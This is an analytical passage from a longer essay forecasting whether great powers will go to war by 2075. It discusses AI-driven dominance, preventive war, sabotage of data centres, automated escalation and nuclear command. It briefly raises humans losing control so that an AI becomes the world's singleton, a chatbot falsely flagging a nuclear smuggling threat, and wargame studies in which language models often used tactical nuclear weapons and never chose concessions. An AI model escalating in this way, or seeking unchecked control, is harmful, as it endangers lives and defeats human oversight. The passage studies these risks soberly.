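The last route ends great-power war by leaving only one great power. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, but it could also be a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces.

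Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. A singleton could stop arms races because it would have no rivals, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. But if it turned out badly, no other country could overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or offer an example of something better.

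Aschenbrenner describes how AI could give one state military dominance over its rivals. Billions of automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leading state would then be able to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missiles, sabotage them with millions of mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance and that even a few months might be enough.

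He uses the Gulf War of 1991 as a comparison, and says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. This supports his view of ordinary battles but not his claim about nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If the coalition had expected to lose even one city, it would probably have behaved very differently.

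Aschenbrenner bases that claim on what superintelligence might invent. Fearon objects that nobody can plan sensibly if they assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit. It also takes time to fund and build new weapons and train people to use them. Aschenbrenner could answer that robots will run the factories, which would shorten the delay. But even with robot factories, an attacker could not fully test a disarming strike before launching it. Fearon therefore has the better argument for the next decade or two, though it becomes less certain closer to 2075.

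Military dominance might not bring political control. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq despite ample military strength. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union installed communist governments in eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. But past conquerors needed people to govern for them. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robot police and AI that could detect disloyalty would not need them, and would also be safe from coups and uprisings.

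A world dictatorship of this kind would pass the test for 2075 if it had risen without a great-power war, because it would have no other great power to fight. Most people would call this subjection, and it might not even be peaceful. Rome had no rival of its own size around the Mediterranean after 30 BC, but in AD 69 its armies fought one another for the throne, and the empire had four emperors in a year. Anyone who forecasts peace through dominance should say whether civil wars count and who could remove the rulers.

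The transition to one state's permanent control might be more dangerous than the result, because a rival that expected it would have a reason to attack while it still could. Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid such an attack by having the United States offer a deal once its victory was certain. In the passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), the United States would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on AI.

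*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why China might not believe such an offer. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The people making the promise may also change their minds or lose office. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gained from it.

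They are more hopeful if the adversary is unsure that dominance is possible, or that the United States would abuse it. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, and it would have to last only until the adversary caught up. The promise is therefore easiest to believe when the adversary already has less reason to attack. Patell and Guest also doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage.

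*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the race to AGI is more dangerous than a nuclear standoff because the loser has no way to strike back. Its model assumes that the winner will dominate completely, which Fearon denies. If the loser keeps its nuclear weapons, coming second is unpleasant but survivable. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, cautions that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief in dominance could be as dangerous as a true one.

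Dominance also requires the winner to control its own AI. Amadori and colleagues identify whether it could do so as the main disagreement between people who expect one state to dominate and those who expect AI to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. If the winner lost control, the AI might become the singleton, and great powers would stop fighting only because they could no longer decide anything.

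### Which routes fit together

Mutual vulnerability and abundance are compatible reasons for peace, because vulnerability makes war more harmful to both sides and abundance makes winning less valuable. Better information is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Two governments can bargain better if each knows how many submarines the other has, but if each knows where the other's submarines are, neither can rely on retaliation. An AI that made everything visible could remove the misjudgements that cause wars, but also the fear of retaliation that prevents them. Treaties would have to reveal numbers and keep locations hidden, as Cold War agreements mostly did.

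Dominance by force can succeed only if mutual vulnerability fails. Evidence for Fearon's argument is therefore evidence against Aschenbrenner's, and forecasters cannot count the two as separate reasons for optimism. If deterrence broke down, dominance might eventually restore peace, but the world would first have to get through the breakdown, when a great-power war would be most likely.

Dominance could also come from agreement, and no sharp line separates this from a strong treaty. If every advanced chip operated under rules that no government could change alone, the body that signed those rules would have some of the powers of a singleton. States with secure nuclear weapons could create such a body without conquering anyone. But Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars, so governments may agree to share power only after a disaster.

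The most plausible route to peace combines secure nuclear forces, treaties that slow sudden shifts in power, and economic growth that both sides share. Only the nuclear forces exist today on the scale required. The treaties and shared growth would mainly reduce the risk of a limited war over somewhere like Taiwan, which nuclear deterrence does not rule out.

### Whether people can stop fighting

Some people think the pursuit of peace is hopeless because war is part of being human. Weiss's chapter *The Future of War* (2021) draws on archaeology, anthropology and history to argue that war and humanity are inseparable, so ending one would end the other. It still offers practical advice on making war less likely.

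Human nature is a poor explanation for changes in how often people fight. Denmark and Sweden went to war repeatedly until 1814 and have not since, though human nature did not change. Even if Weiss is right that some people will always fight, it does not follow that the United States and China will fight each other.

His view is a stronger objection to forecasts of permanent peace than to forecasts of peace for a few decades. If the chance of a great-power war were only 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one would be 95% over 50 years but 37% over 1,000. A forecaster can therefore accept that people will never give up war and still expect the great powers not to fight each other before 2075.

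## Testing the case for a great-power war

Nuclear weapons make it very unattractive to conquer a great power, but a great-power war could start without anyone attempting conquest. It could start with a missile strike on data centres, or with two fleets of drones firing on each other over the Taiwan Strait. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND list what might lead to one:

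- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders attack because they fear that a rival will gain such an advantage.
- Machines make aggression cheaper in lives and money.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to distract their people with a war abroad.
- A military AI does something that nobody intended.
- AI gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

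They think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further. These restraints work better against some dangers than others. Human oversight, for example, can catch a machine's mistake but does little to stop a preventive war, which leaders choose deliberately.

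The first item on the list is less dangerous than it looks. In the bargaining model, a state that has become stronger can demand a better deal, and its rival should agree. They fight if the rival doesn't believe the state is stronger, or expects it to demand much more later.

### The condition for preventive war

Fearon's model gives a precise condition for a preventive war. Suppose again that two states dispute a prize worth 100. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, but a later war with only probability *q*. War inflicts losses of *a* on the declining state and *b* on its rival.

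- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 100p − *a*.
- If it waits, its rival will later concede at most 100q + *b*.

Fighting now is better when 100p − *a* is greater than 100q + *b*, or equivalently when 100(p − q) is greater than *a* + *b*. The expected fall in the chance of winning, in percentage points, has to exceed the two sides' total costs.

| Chance of winning, now and later | Costs of war | Value of fighting now | Best deal available later | Result |
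|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 15 and 10 | 45 | 40 | War |
| 0.6, then 0.4 | 15 and 10 | 45 | 50 | Deal possible |
| 0.6, then 0.5 | 3 and 2 | 57 | 52 | War |

In the first row, the fall of 30 points exceeds the total costs of 25. If robots cut those costs to 5, as in the last row, any fall of more than 5 points is enough to prompt an attack. The table also assumes that the declining state would later get the best terms it could hope for. A government that expected worse terms might attack over a smaller fall.

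So far, the example has assumed that the rival has nothing to offer before the balance changes. Now suppose that 10 of the prize's 100 comes from the years before the shift. The rival can let the declining state have all of that, and they can divide the other 90 later. With the original costs and a fall in its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3, the declining state could then get up to 10 + 27 + 10 = 47, slightly more than the 45 it expects from war. With the robots' lower costs, it could get at most 10 + 27 + 2 = 39, well below the 57 it expects from war. A sudden shift is more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves the rival fewer years in which to make concessions.

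A country that is ahead in AI could offer its rival access to its AI, which would reduce the shift in power between them. But leaders may refuse such a deal out of pride. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that they may be very reluctant to give up national autonomy, even when the world needs them to coordinate.

Robots reduce the losses that states expect from war, but nuclear weapons add much of them back. Suppose that any war between the two states has a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear exchange in which each would lose 200. That adds 20 to each side's expected losses, so their combined total rises from 5 to 45, and a fall of 30 points no longer justifies an attack. This deters an attack only if leaders believe that a limited war could escalate.

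A government also has to guess how large the shift in power will be. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a rival's AI will cut the government's chance of winning a war from 60% to 10%, and otherwise expects no change. The expected fall is 15 percentage points, which is too little to justify war if the costs of fighting are equivalent to 25 points, but enough if they are equivalent to 5. Since the breakthrough probably won't happen, the government would do better to wait for clearer evidence, unless it thinks the evidence will come too late.

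### Whether great powers would attack an AI programme

Great powers have passed up preventive wars before. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked. The nuclear programmes that states did bomb belonged to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025. A strike on Chinese or American data centres would be much more dangerous, since both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

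Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung give further reasons for doubt in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks or missiles might not stop a rival's programme anyway. A government also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

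The first of these reasons is getting weaker. Rendall and his co-authors themselves suggest that AI that helps build better AI may already be an early stage of that process. Governments that ignored superintelligence in 2024 may no longer do so by 2030.

Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a different reason to expect restraint. China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy or steal the results and put them to use faster. In that case, bombing the laboratories would destroy work that China hoped to obtain.

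Taiwan makes the problem harder because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. In his 1995 article, Fearon explains that territory that increases military power is hard to bargain over because whoever receives it can use that power to demand more. If Taiwan's factories determine who leads in AI, even a partial concession over the island could shift the balance of power. A war over Taiwan could still start for reasons that predate AI, but AI would raise the stakes.

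### Fear of a disarming strike

Even if Fearon is right that nuclear forces will survive AI, Mueller's warning about false beliefs still applies. A government that expected its rival to find all its submarines soon might attack, even if no AI could find them.

On the path to war, a government would first come to believe that its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. It would then put more missiles on alert, give local commanders permission to fire, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. In a later crisis, it would mistake an exercise or a computer failure for the start of the attack it feared.

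Even a frightened government has a strong reason to hold back, because striking first also brings retaliation. Suppose it would suffer damage of 1,000 if the enemy struck first and 800 if it struck first. Striking makes sense only if the government is at least 80% sure that an attack is coming. If striking first would cut the damage to 400, being 40% sure is enough. The technologies that matter most are therefore those that make a first strike appear to limit the damage, such as missile shields and better tracking of mobile launchers.

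The Soviet Union went through something like this in the early 1980s. In 1981 the KGB began an operation called RYAN to look for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack. A computer model compared the overall strength of the two countries. According to a secret American report from 1990, released in 2015, the model put Soviet strength at 45% of America's by 1984, and Soviet officials regarded anything below 40% as dangerous. In November 1983 a NATO exercise led the Soviet Union to put some nuclear forces on higher alert. The United States wasn't planning an attack, and the Soviet Union didn't launch one, though historians disagree about how close it came.

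China may be shortening its reaction time. The Pentagon says China is making progress towards being able to launch a counterstrike on warning of incoming missiles, before they land. The Arms Control Association notes that a recent Chinese policy paper mentions improvements to early warning and rapid response but does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Such a posture makes a disarming strike against China harder, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

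Mueller advises whichever country leads in AI to avoid exaggerating the technology's military potential. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, since AI companies attract investors by exaggerating it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to promote stability. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert tampering, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would have much reason to try.

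In the bargaining model, successful sabotage would prevent the shift in power and remove the reason for a larger war. Critics doubt that sabotage would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and his co-authors consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. From outside, a bid for world dominance could also look like an ordinary commercial training run, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

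The threat of retaliation may not prevent sabotage either. Mueller and two RAND colleagues argue that a state losing the race might accept retaliation, as a chess player might sacrifice a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China's AI industry were far behind America's, China might accept losing its own data centres as long as America lost more. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something else that China valued, which would widen the conflict.

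Mueller also considers whether a country could reassure its rivals by leaving its AI industry open to attack. He thinks this would be difficult for the United States. Its AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies, whose owners would presumably object. A country also can't make its data centres as safe as possible while keeping them vulnerable enough to reassure a rival.

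Covert sabotage is the most likely form of attack, because the attacker can hope to avoid being identified. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it or starting a war. If sabotage of AI had similar results, the great powers would gain some time and have more reasons to distrust each other, but would probably not go to war. Mueller recommends getting better at identifying attackers, which would help deter covert attacks without threatening anyone.

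### Escalation at machine speed

Brundage's "flash war" could start without a leader's decision. Each side lets software control some of its defences because people are too slow to stop a swarm of drones or a cyberattack. Neither side can test its software against the enemy's, so a harmless or accidental move could make the two systems open fire on each other.

Such an exchange could pass the threshold for a great-power war quickly. An American aircraft carrier has about 5,000 people aboard, so losing one could kill more than 1,000. But a longer war would still require leaders to keep fighting once they knew what had happened. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. In March 2022 India mistakenly fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

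Pakistan had time to work out what had happened, and automated defences might remove that time. But faster defences are not always more dangerous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An automated system acting on the ship's data might not have fired.

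Even very rare failures matter if machines confront each other often enough. Suppose that automated forces of two great powers clash by mistake ten times a year, and that each clash has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a war. Over 49 years, the chance of at least one war is about 39%. If the chance per clash is 1 in 10,000, it is about 5%. Nobody knows which chance per clash is closer to the truth, and accidents among slower, human-controlled forces provide little evidence.

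*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that decision-makers who know the risks might become more cautious about using algorithms for early warning and strikes, which could reduce the danger. Such caution is plausible for nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be fatal and a few minutes' delay may be acceptable. It is less likely for missile defence at sea, because a ship that waits for a human decision may not survive.

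### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A North Korean law of 2022 orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's nuclear command, though it doesn't specify whether a machine would launch it.

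AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will remain a political decision. It bases this partly on the understanding on human control that the United States and China reached in November 2024, under Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, and on a similar principle in American law.

These promises cover only the last step of a long process. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American air force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many other networks feed information into them. The article predicts that AI will enter some of these systems within a decade. A president could keep the sole power to launch and still depend on software for the warning, the estimate of damage and the list of options.

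In September 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) also reported that experts find it increasingly hard to separate nuclear decisions from conventional ones. An AI that recommends a conventional air strike might choose a radar station that the enemy also uses to detect nuclear missiles.

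A person can catch a warning system's mistake. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. A capable AI might have reached the same conclusion. But Petrov was willing to distrust his warning system, and an officer who had watched an AI give correct answers for years might not question it.

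Automation could occasionally reduce the pressure to fire. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the Dead Hand, that could order retaliation after an attack had killed the leaders. By most accounts, it still needed officers in a bunker. With such a system, a leader who saw an unclear warning could wait, because retaliation did not depend on his survival. Rendall and his co-authors fear that a weaker state would automate its launch decisions, and they add that its AI might miss something people would grasp at once.

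### Wrong information and a Chinese ship

AI has already contributed to one dangerous misjudgement. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot falsely identified a nuclear smuggling threat. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and a source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war" (Ruberry, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, 2026).

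Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary disasters to notice this real one. The incident deserves attention, but the claim that it almost started a war comes from a single unnamed source. Stopping a cargo ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it and found none. That mistake did not involve AI, and although China was furious, the two countries did not fight.

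The bigger risk is that AI makes such errors more frequent and harder to notice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and reinforce their blind spots. For example, an analyst who once checked ten reports a day may now receive a thousand, all fluent and confident in tone.

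### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested what AI models do when they have to lead a country or advise its leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the player affected learned of the change.

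| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, after the model had chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

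GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. But the result resembles preventive war, in which a state that sees its chances running out takes a gamble it would otherwise refuse.

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI ran a simpler test with many more responses. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

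Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8% and 23% of their answers. On average, the models chose a threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may not be bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies.

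The two experiments appear to disagree about nuclear use partly because they count different things. Payne counted the games in which a model used nuclear weapons, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using them each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. The remaining difference probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating and every game had a winner.

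The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same escalation question, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model's recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others. An officer who asked once could get a nuclear threat by chance. This inconsistency weakens Kreps's hope that rivals with similar AI would find each other easier to understand, since even a single model often gave different answers to the same question.

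None of this shows that a government would start a nuclear war on a chatbot's advice. The models did not have to answer to voters or live with the deaths a war would cause. Jensen and colleagues did not compare them with human experts, though they cite a simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national security experts. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may behave differently.

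Human advisers can be hawkish too. In 1962 several of John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and he overruled them. The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles and Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. An adviser like the models in Payne's games would not have suggested that bargain. The most important experiments for a forecast would test whether leaders notice when their advisers leave out such an option, and neither study did that.

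### Which dangers depend on AGI

Present AI systems can already cause machine-speed escalation and give bad advice, and simple robots can make wars cheaper, so none of these requires AGI. Fear of a disarming strike requires only a belief that AGI, or some narrower technology, is about to make one possible.

For AI to lead a government to start a war to distract the public, it would have to cause serious upheaval, which could happen before AGI if many people lost their jobs quickly. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis and did not expect Britain to fight for them. A leader who wants a popular victory has good reason to choose a weak opponent, so this path is more likely to lead to a small war that draws in great powers than to a direct attack on one.

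A very large and sudden shift in power probably does require AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of superintelligence altogether because governments in a hurry spend less time on safety. This third danger probably requires AGI too. It would not count as a great-power war unless states fought each other, but a government that thought a rival was about to lose control of its AI would have another reason to attack, even if it did not fear the rival itself.

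It would also have a reason to help. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors want governments to share methods of controlling AI in the same way. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. China's public behaviour is only weak evidence, because a government that was racing might hide it. But the United States has allowed exports of some advanced chips to China, which it would hardly do if it were certain that AI would soon decide who rules the world.

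A rival can launch a preventive war over AGI only if it sees the shift in power coming and still has time to stop it. If AGI came as a complete surprise, nobody could fight a war to prevent it. A widely predicted breakthrough that took several years to arrive would give governments more time both to negotiate and to attack.

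## Testing the case for permanent machine conflict

Great powers that consider open war too dangerous could still let their machines fight. The forecast of permanent machine conflict rests on a three-step argument:

- Machines lower the political price of using force, so governments use it more often.
- Losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing a person, so clashes stay small.
- Small losses put little pressure on anyone to settle, so the fighting does not end.

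Gartzke's forecast of frequent, indecisive conflict covers most of this, but not the permanence. The evidence is strongest on retaliation and weakest on permanence.

### The political price of force

A leader who sends soldiers into danger may have to answer for their deaths. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) argues that every such decision has a political downside, and that autonomous weapons change how leaders weigh it. Sterbenz and Trager write in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that automation lets states use force from a distance at "startlingly low cost".

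People who accept this disagree about whether it is bad. Philip Alston, a United Nations human rights expert, objected to drones because they make killing easier for a state that risks none of its own forces. Rabkin and Yoo quote him in *Striking Power* but are more hopeful. They think robotic and cyber weapons could make wars shorter and less violent, and make it easier for Western countries to stop a massacre abroad.

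RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation finished in August 2023 and published in July 2026, examines the claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent will do. In its model, major powers confront each other over a third country, and better autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a state's chance of winning, reducing the war's economic cost, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase the temptation for America's rivals to attack a third country.

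The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and make mobilising cheaper, rather than to make fighting cheaper. A rival would then be more likely to believe an American promise to defend the third country. Military robots can therefore also help prevent a war, depending on which costs they reduce and for whom.

The same study also surveyed Russians about a proposed military intervention. The use of robots made no significant difference to their support, while moral arguments had the most influence. One hypothetical scenario can't establish how Russians would react to a real war, but the result fits what has happened in Ukraine, where the Russian government has kept fighting despite enormous losses. If soldiers' deaths do little to restrain a government, replacing soldiers with machines would not make it much more willing to fight.

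European survey results are similarly mixed. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, asked 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about retaliation for an imaginary terrorist attack. People in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, but telling them that drones reduce the danger to their own troops made no significant difference, perhaps because they already knew this.

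Military officers care about that danger. In a wargame described in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked seven teams with military experience how they would gather intelligence near a hostile border. Six sent only a drone, and the seventh sent a drone and a crewed plane. "Don't risk a life, send unmanned," one naval officer advised. But the teams already had a mission and chose only how to carry it out, so the game does not show that drones lead to more missions.

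Drones seem to make some governments use force more often, at least against enemies who can't easily hit back. The best real-world evidence comes from Pakistan, where the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes between 2004 and 2018. It very rarely sent troops across the border, and it is hard to imagine any president approving 400 commando raids instead.

### A lost drone and a lost pilot

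In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether having a pilot on board explains such differences.

He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. The fictional country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three learned that they had lost a plane and its crew of four.

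All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35. The discussions also support his explanation. Members of teams that had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

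In earlier surveys, Lin-Greenberg asked 78 American officers and 1,609 members of the public about a similar incident. The table shows how many wanted a military response, meaning a show of force or a limited air strike.

| What the United States lost | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| A drone | 37% | 20% |
| A crewed plane, but rescuers saved the pilot | 53% | 36% |
| A crewed plane, and the enemy captured the pilot | 68% | 50% |
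| A crewed plane and its pilot's life | 81% | 47% |

Only about 20 officers answered each version, so their percentages are rough. But the larger public survey shows the same gap between drones and crewed planes, even when the pilot survived.

Americans may be unusual, though. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked people whether they would shoot down the next enemy aircraft after losing one of their own over disputed territory. Its report, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, found that 23% of the American public sample would do so after losing a drone, and 64% after losing a crewed plane. Among the Indians surveyed, the difference was not statistically significant, because many wanted to escalate even after losing only a drone. CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to clashes across a disputed border. If so, restraint over lost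 drones could be weakest in the kind of long rivalry where machine conflict seems most likely.

Drones also attract more attacks. Lin-Greenberg asked officers what they would do about an armed aircraft that approached a friendly base and ignored radio calls. About 51% were prepared to shoot it down if it was a drone, and 10% if it had a pilot.

This complicates the claim that drones keep crises small. In the table, officers were 2.2 times as likely to want a military response after a pilot's death as after the loss of a drone. If countries lose drones more than 2.2 times as often as they would have lost pilots, the total number of military responses goes up, so the rivalry could become more dangerous overall even if each clash is safer.

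All these experiments were about losing an aircraft. A drone attack can also kill people, and the response may then be very different. Militias backed by Iran attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 150 times between October 2023 and January 2024 without killing a soldier, and the American response was limited. Then a drone killed three soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

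### Why fighting stops

Research on how wars end gives some support to the idea that bloodless fighting could continue indefinitely. The political scientist William Zartman argues that enemies become ready to negotiate in a "mutually hurting stalemate", when neither can win and both are suffering. If machines did the fighting, a stalemate might not hurt either side enough to make it negotiate.

Public opinion could also matter less. John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. If machines cut casualties to a tenth, a president might expect support to be 15 points higher, though nobody has tested this rule on a war between robots.

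Wars also end when both sides learn enough from the fighting to reach a deal. Branislav Slantchev showed in 2003 how battles and negotiations can gradually bring rivals' expectations together. Machine battles may do this badly because, as Gartzke argues, they reveal little about how much suffering each side would accept. A new drone or software update can also make last month's results out of date.

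Small drones are also cheap enough that a country could keep losing them indefinitely. Losing 100 a day at $1,000 each would cost $36.5 million a year, less than half the price of a modern fighter jet.

But governments give up for reasons other than deaths. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles in November 2023. In March 2025 the United States began bombing them, and it struck more than 1,000 targets over seven weeks. The Houthis shot down at least seven Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each, but killed no Americans. The loss of machines, money and ammunition was still enough to make the United States agree to a truce in May, after spending more than $1 billion.

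The Houthis said that one American strike on a fuel port during the campaign killed more than 70 people. After the truce, they kept firing at Israel, and in July 2025 they sank two merchant ships.

A Cold War contest came closer to pure machine conflict. From 1964 the United States flew reconnaissance drones over China, which shot down roughly twenty of them and displayed the wreckage. According to Lin-Greenberg, Washington generally refused to acknowledge such losses. The flights caused almost no casualties, but they stopped in 1971 because Richard Nixon wanted better relations with China.

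Losing drones instead of people may even make a war easier to stop, because leaders don't have to justify the loss of a drone. A leader who has sent thousands of people to their deaths has to explain what they died for, and may demand more from the enemy as a result.

Long before anyone had drones, some conflicts lasted for decades. Colombia fought the FARC guerrillas for about fifty years, and Fearon found in 2004 that civil wars tend to last longer when rebels can earn money from contraband such as drugs or diamonds. A steady income and a cause that neither side will give up may therefore matter more than the choice of weapon.

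The forecast requires the same parties to keep fighting for 20 years. Suppose a conflict has the same chance of ending every year:

| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2% | 67% |

The forecast could therefore be right even if a typical machine conflict were fairly short. If ten began and each had a 10% chance of ending in any given year, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one lasted 20 years. This assumes that the conflicts end independently of each other and, less plausibly, that ten conflicts begin that really are between machines.

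### Nuclear peace and small wars

Nuclear weapons give great powers a reason to keep their fighting small. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what people now call the stability-instability paradox. The surer two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer they may feel fighting each other on a smaller scale. Deterrence could then prevent a great-power war and encourage machine conflict.

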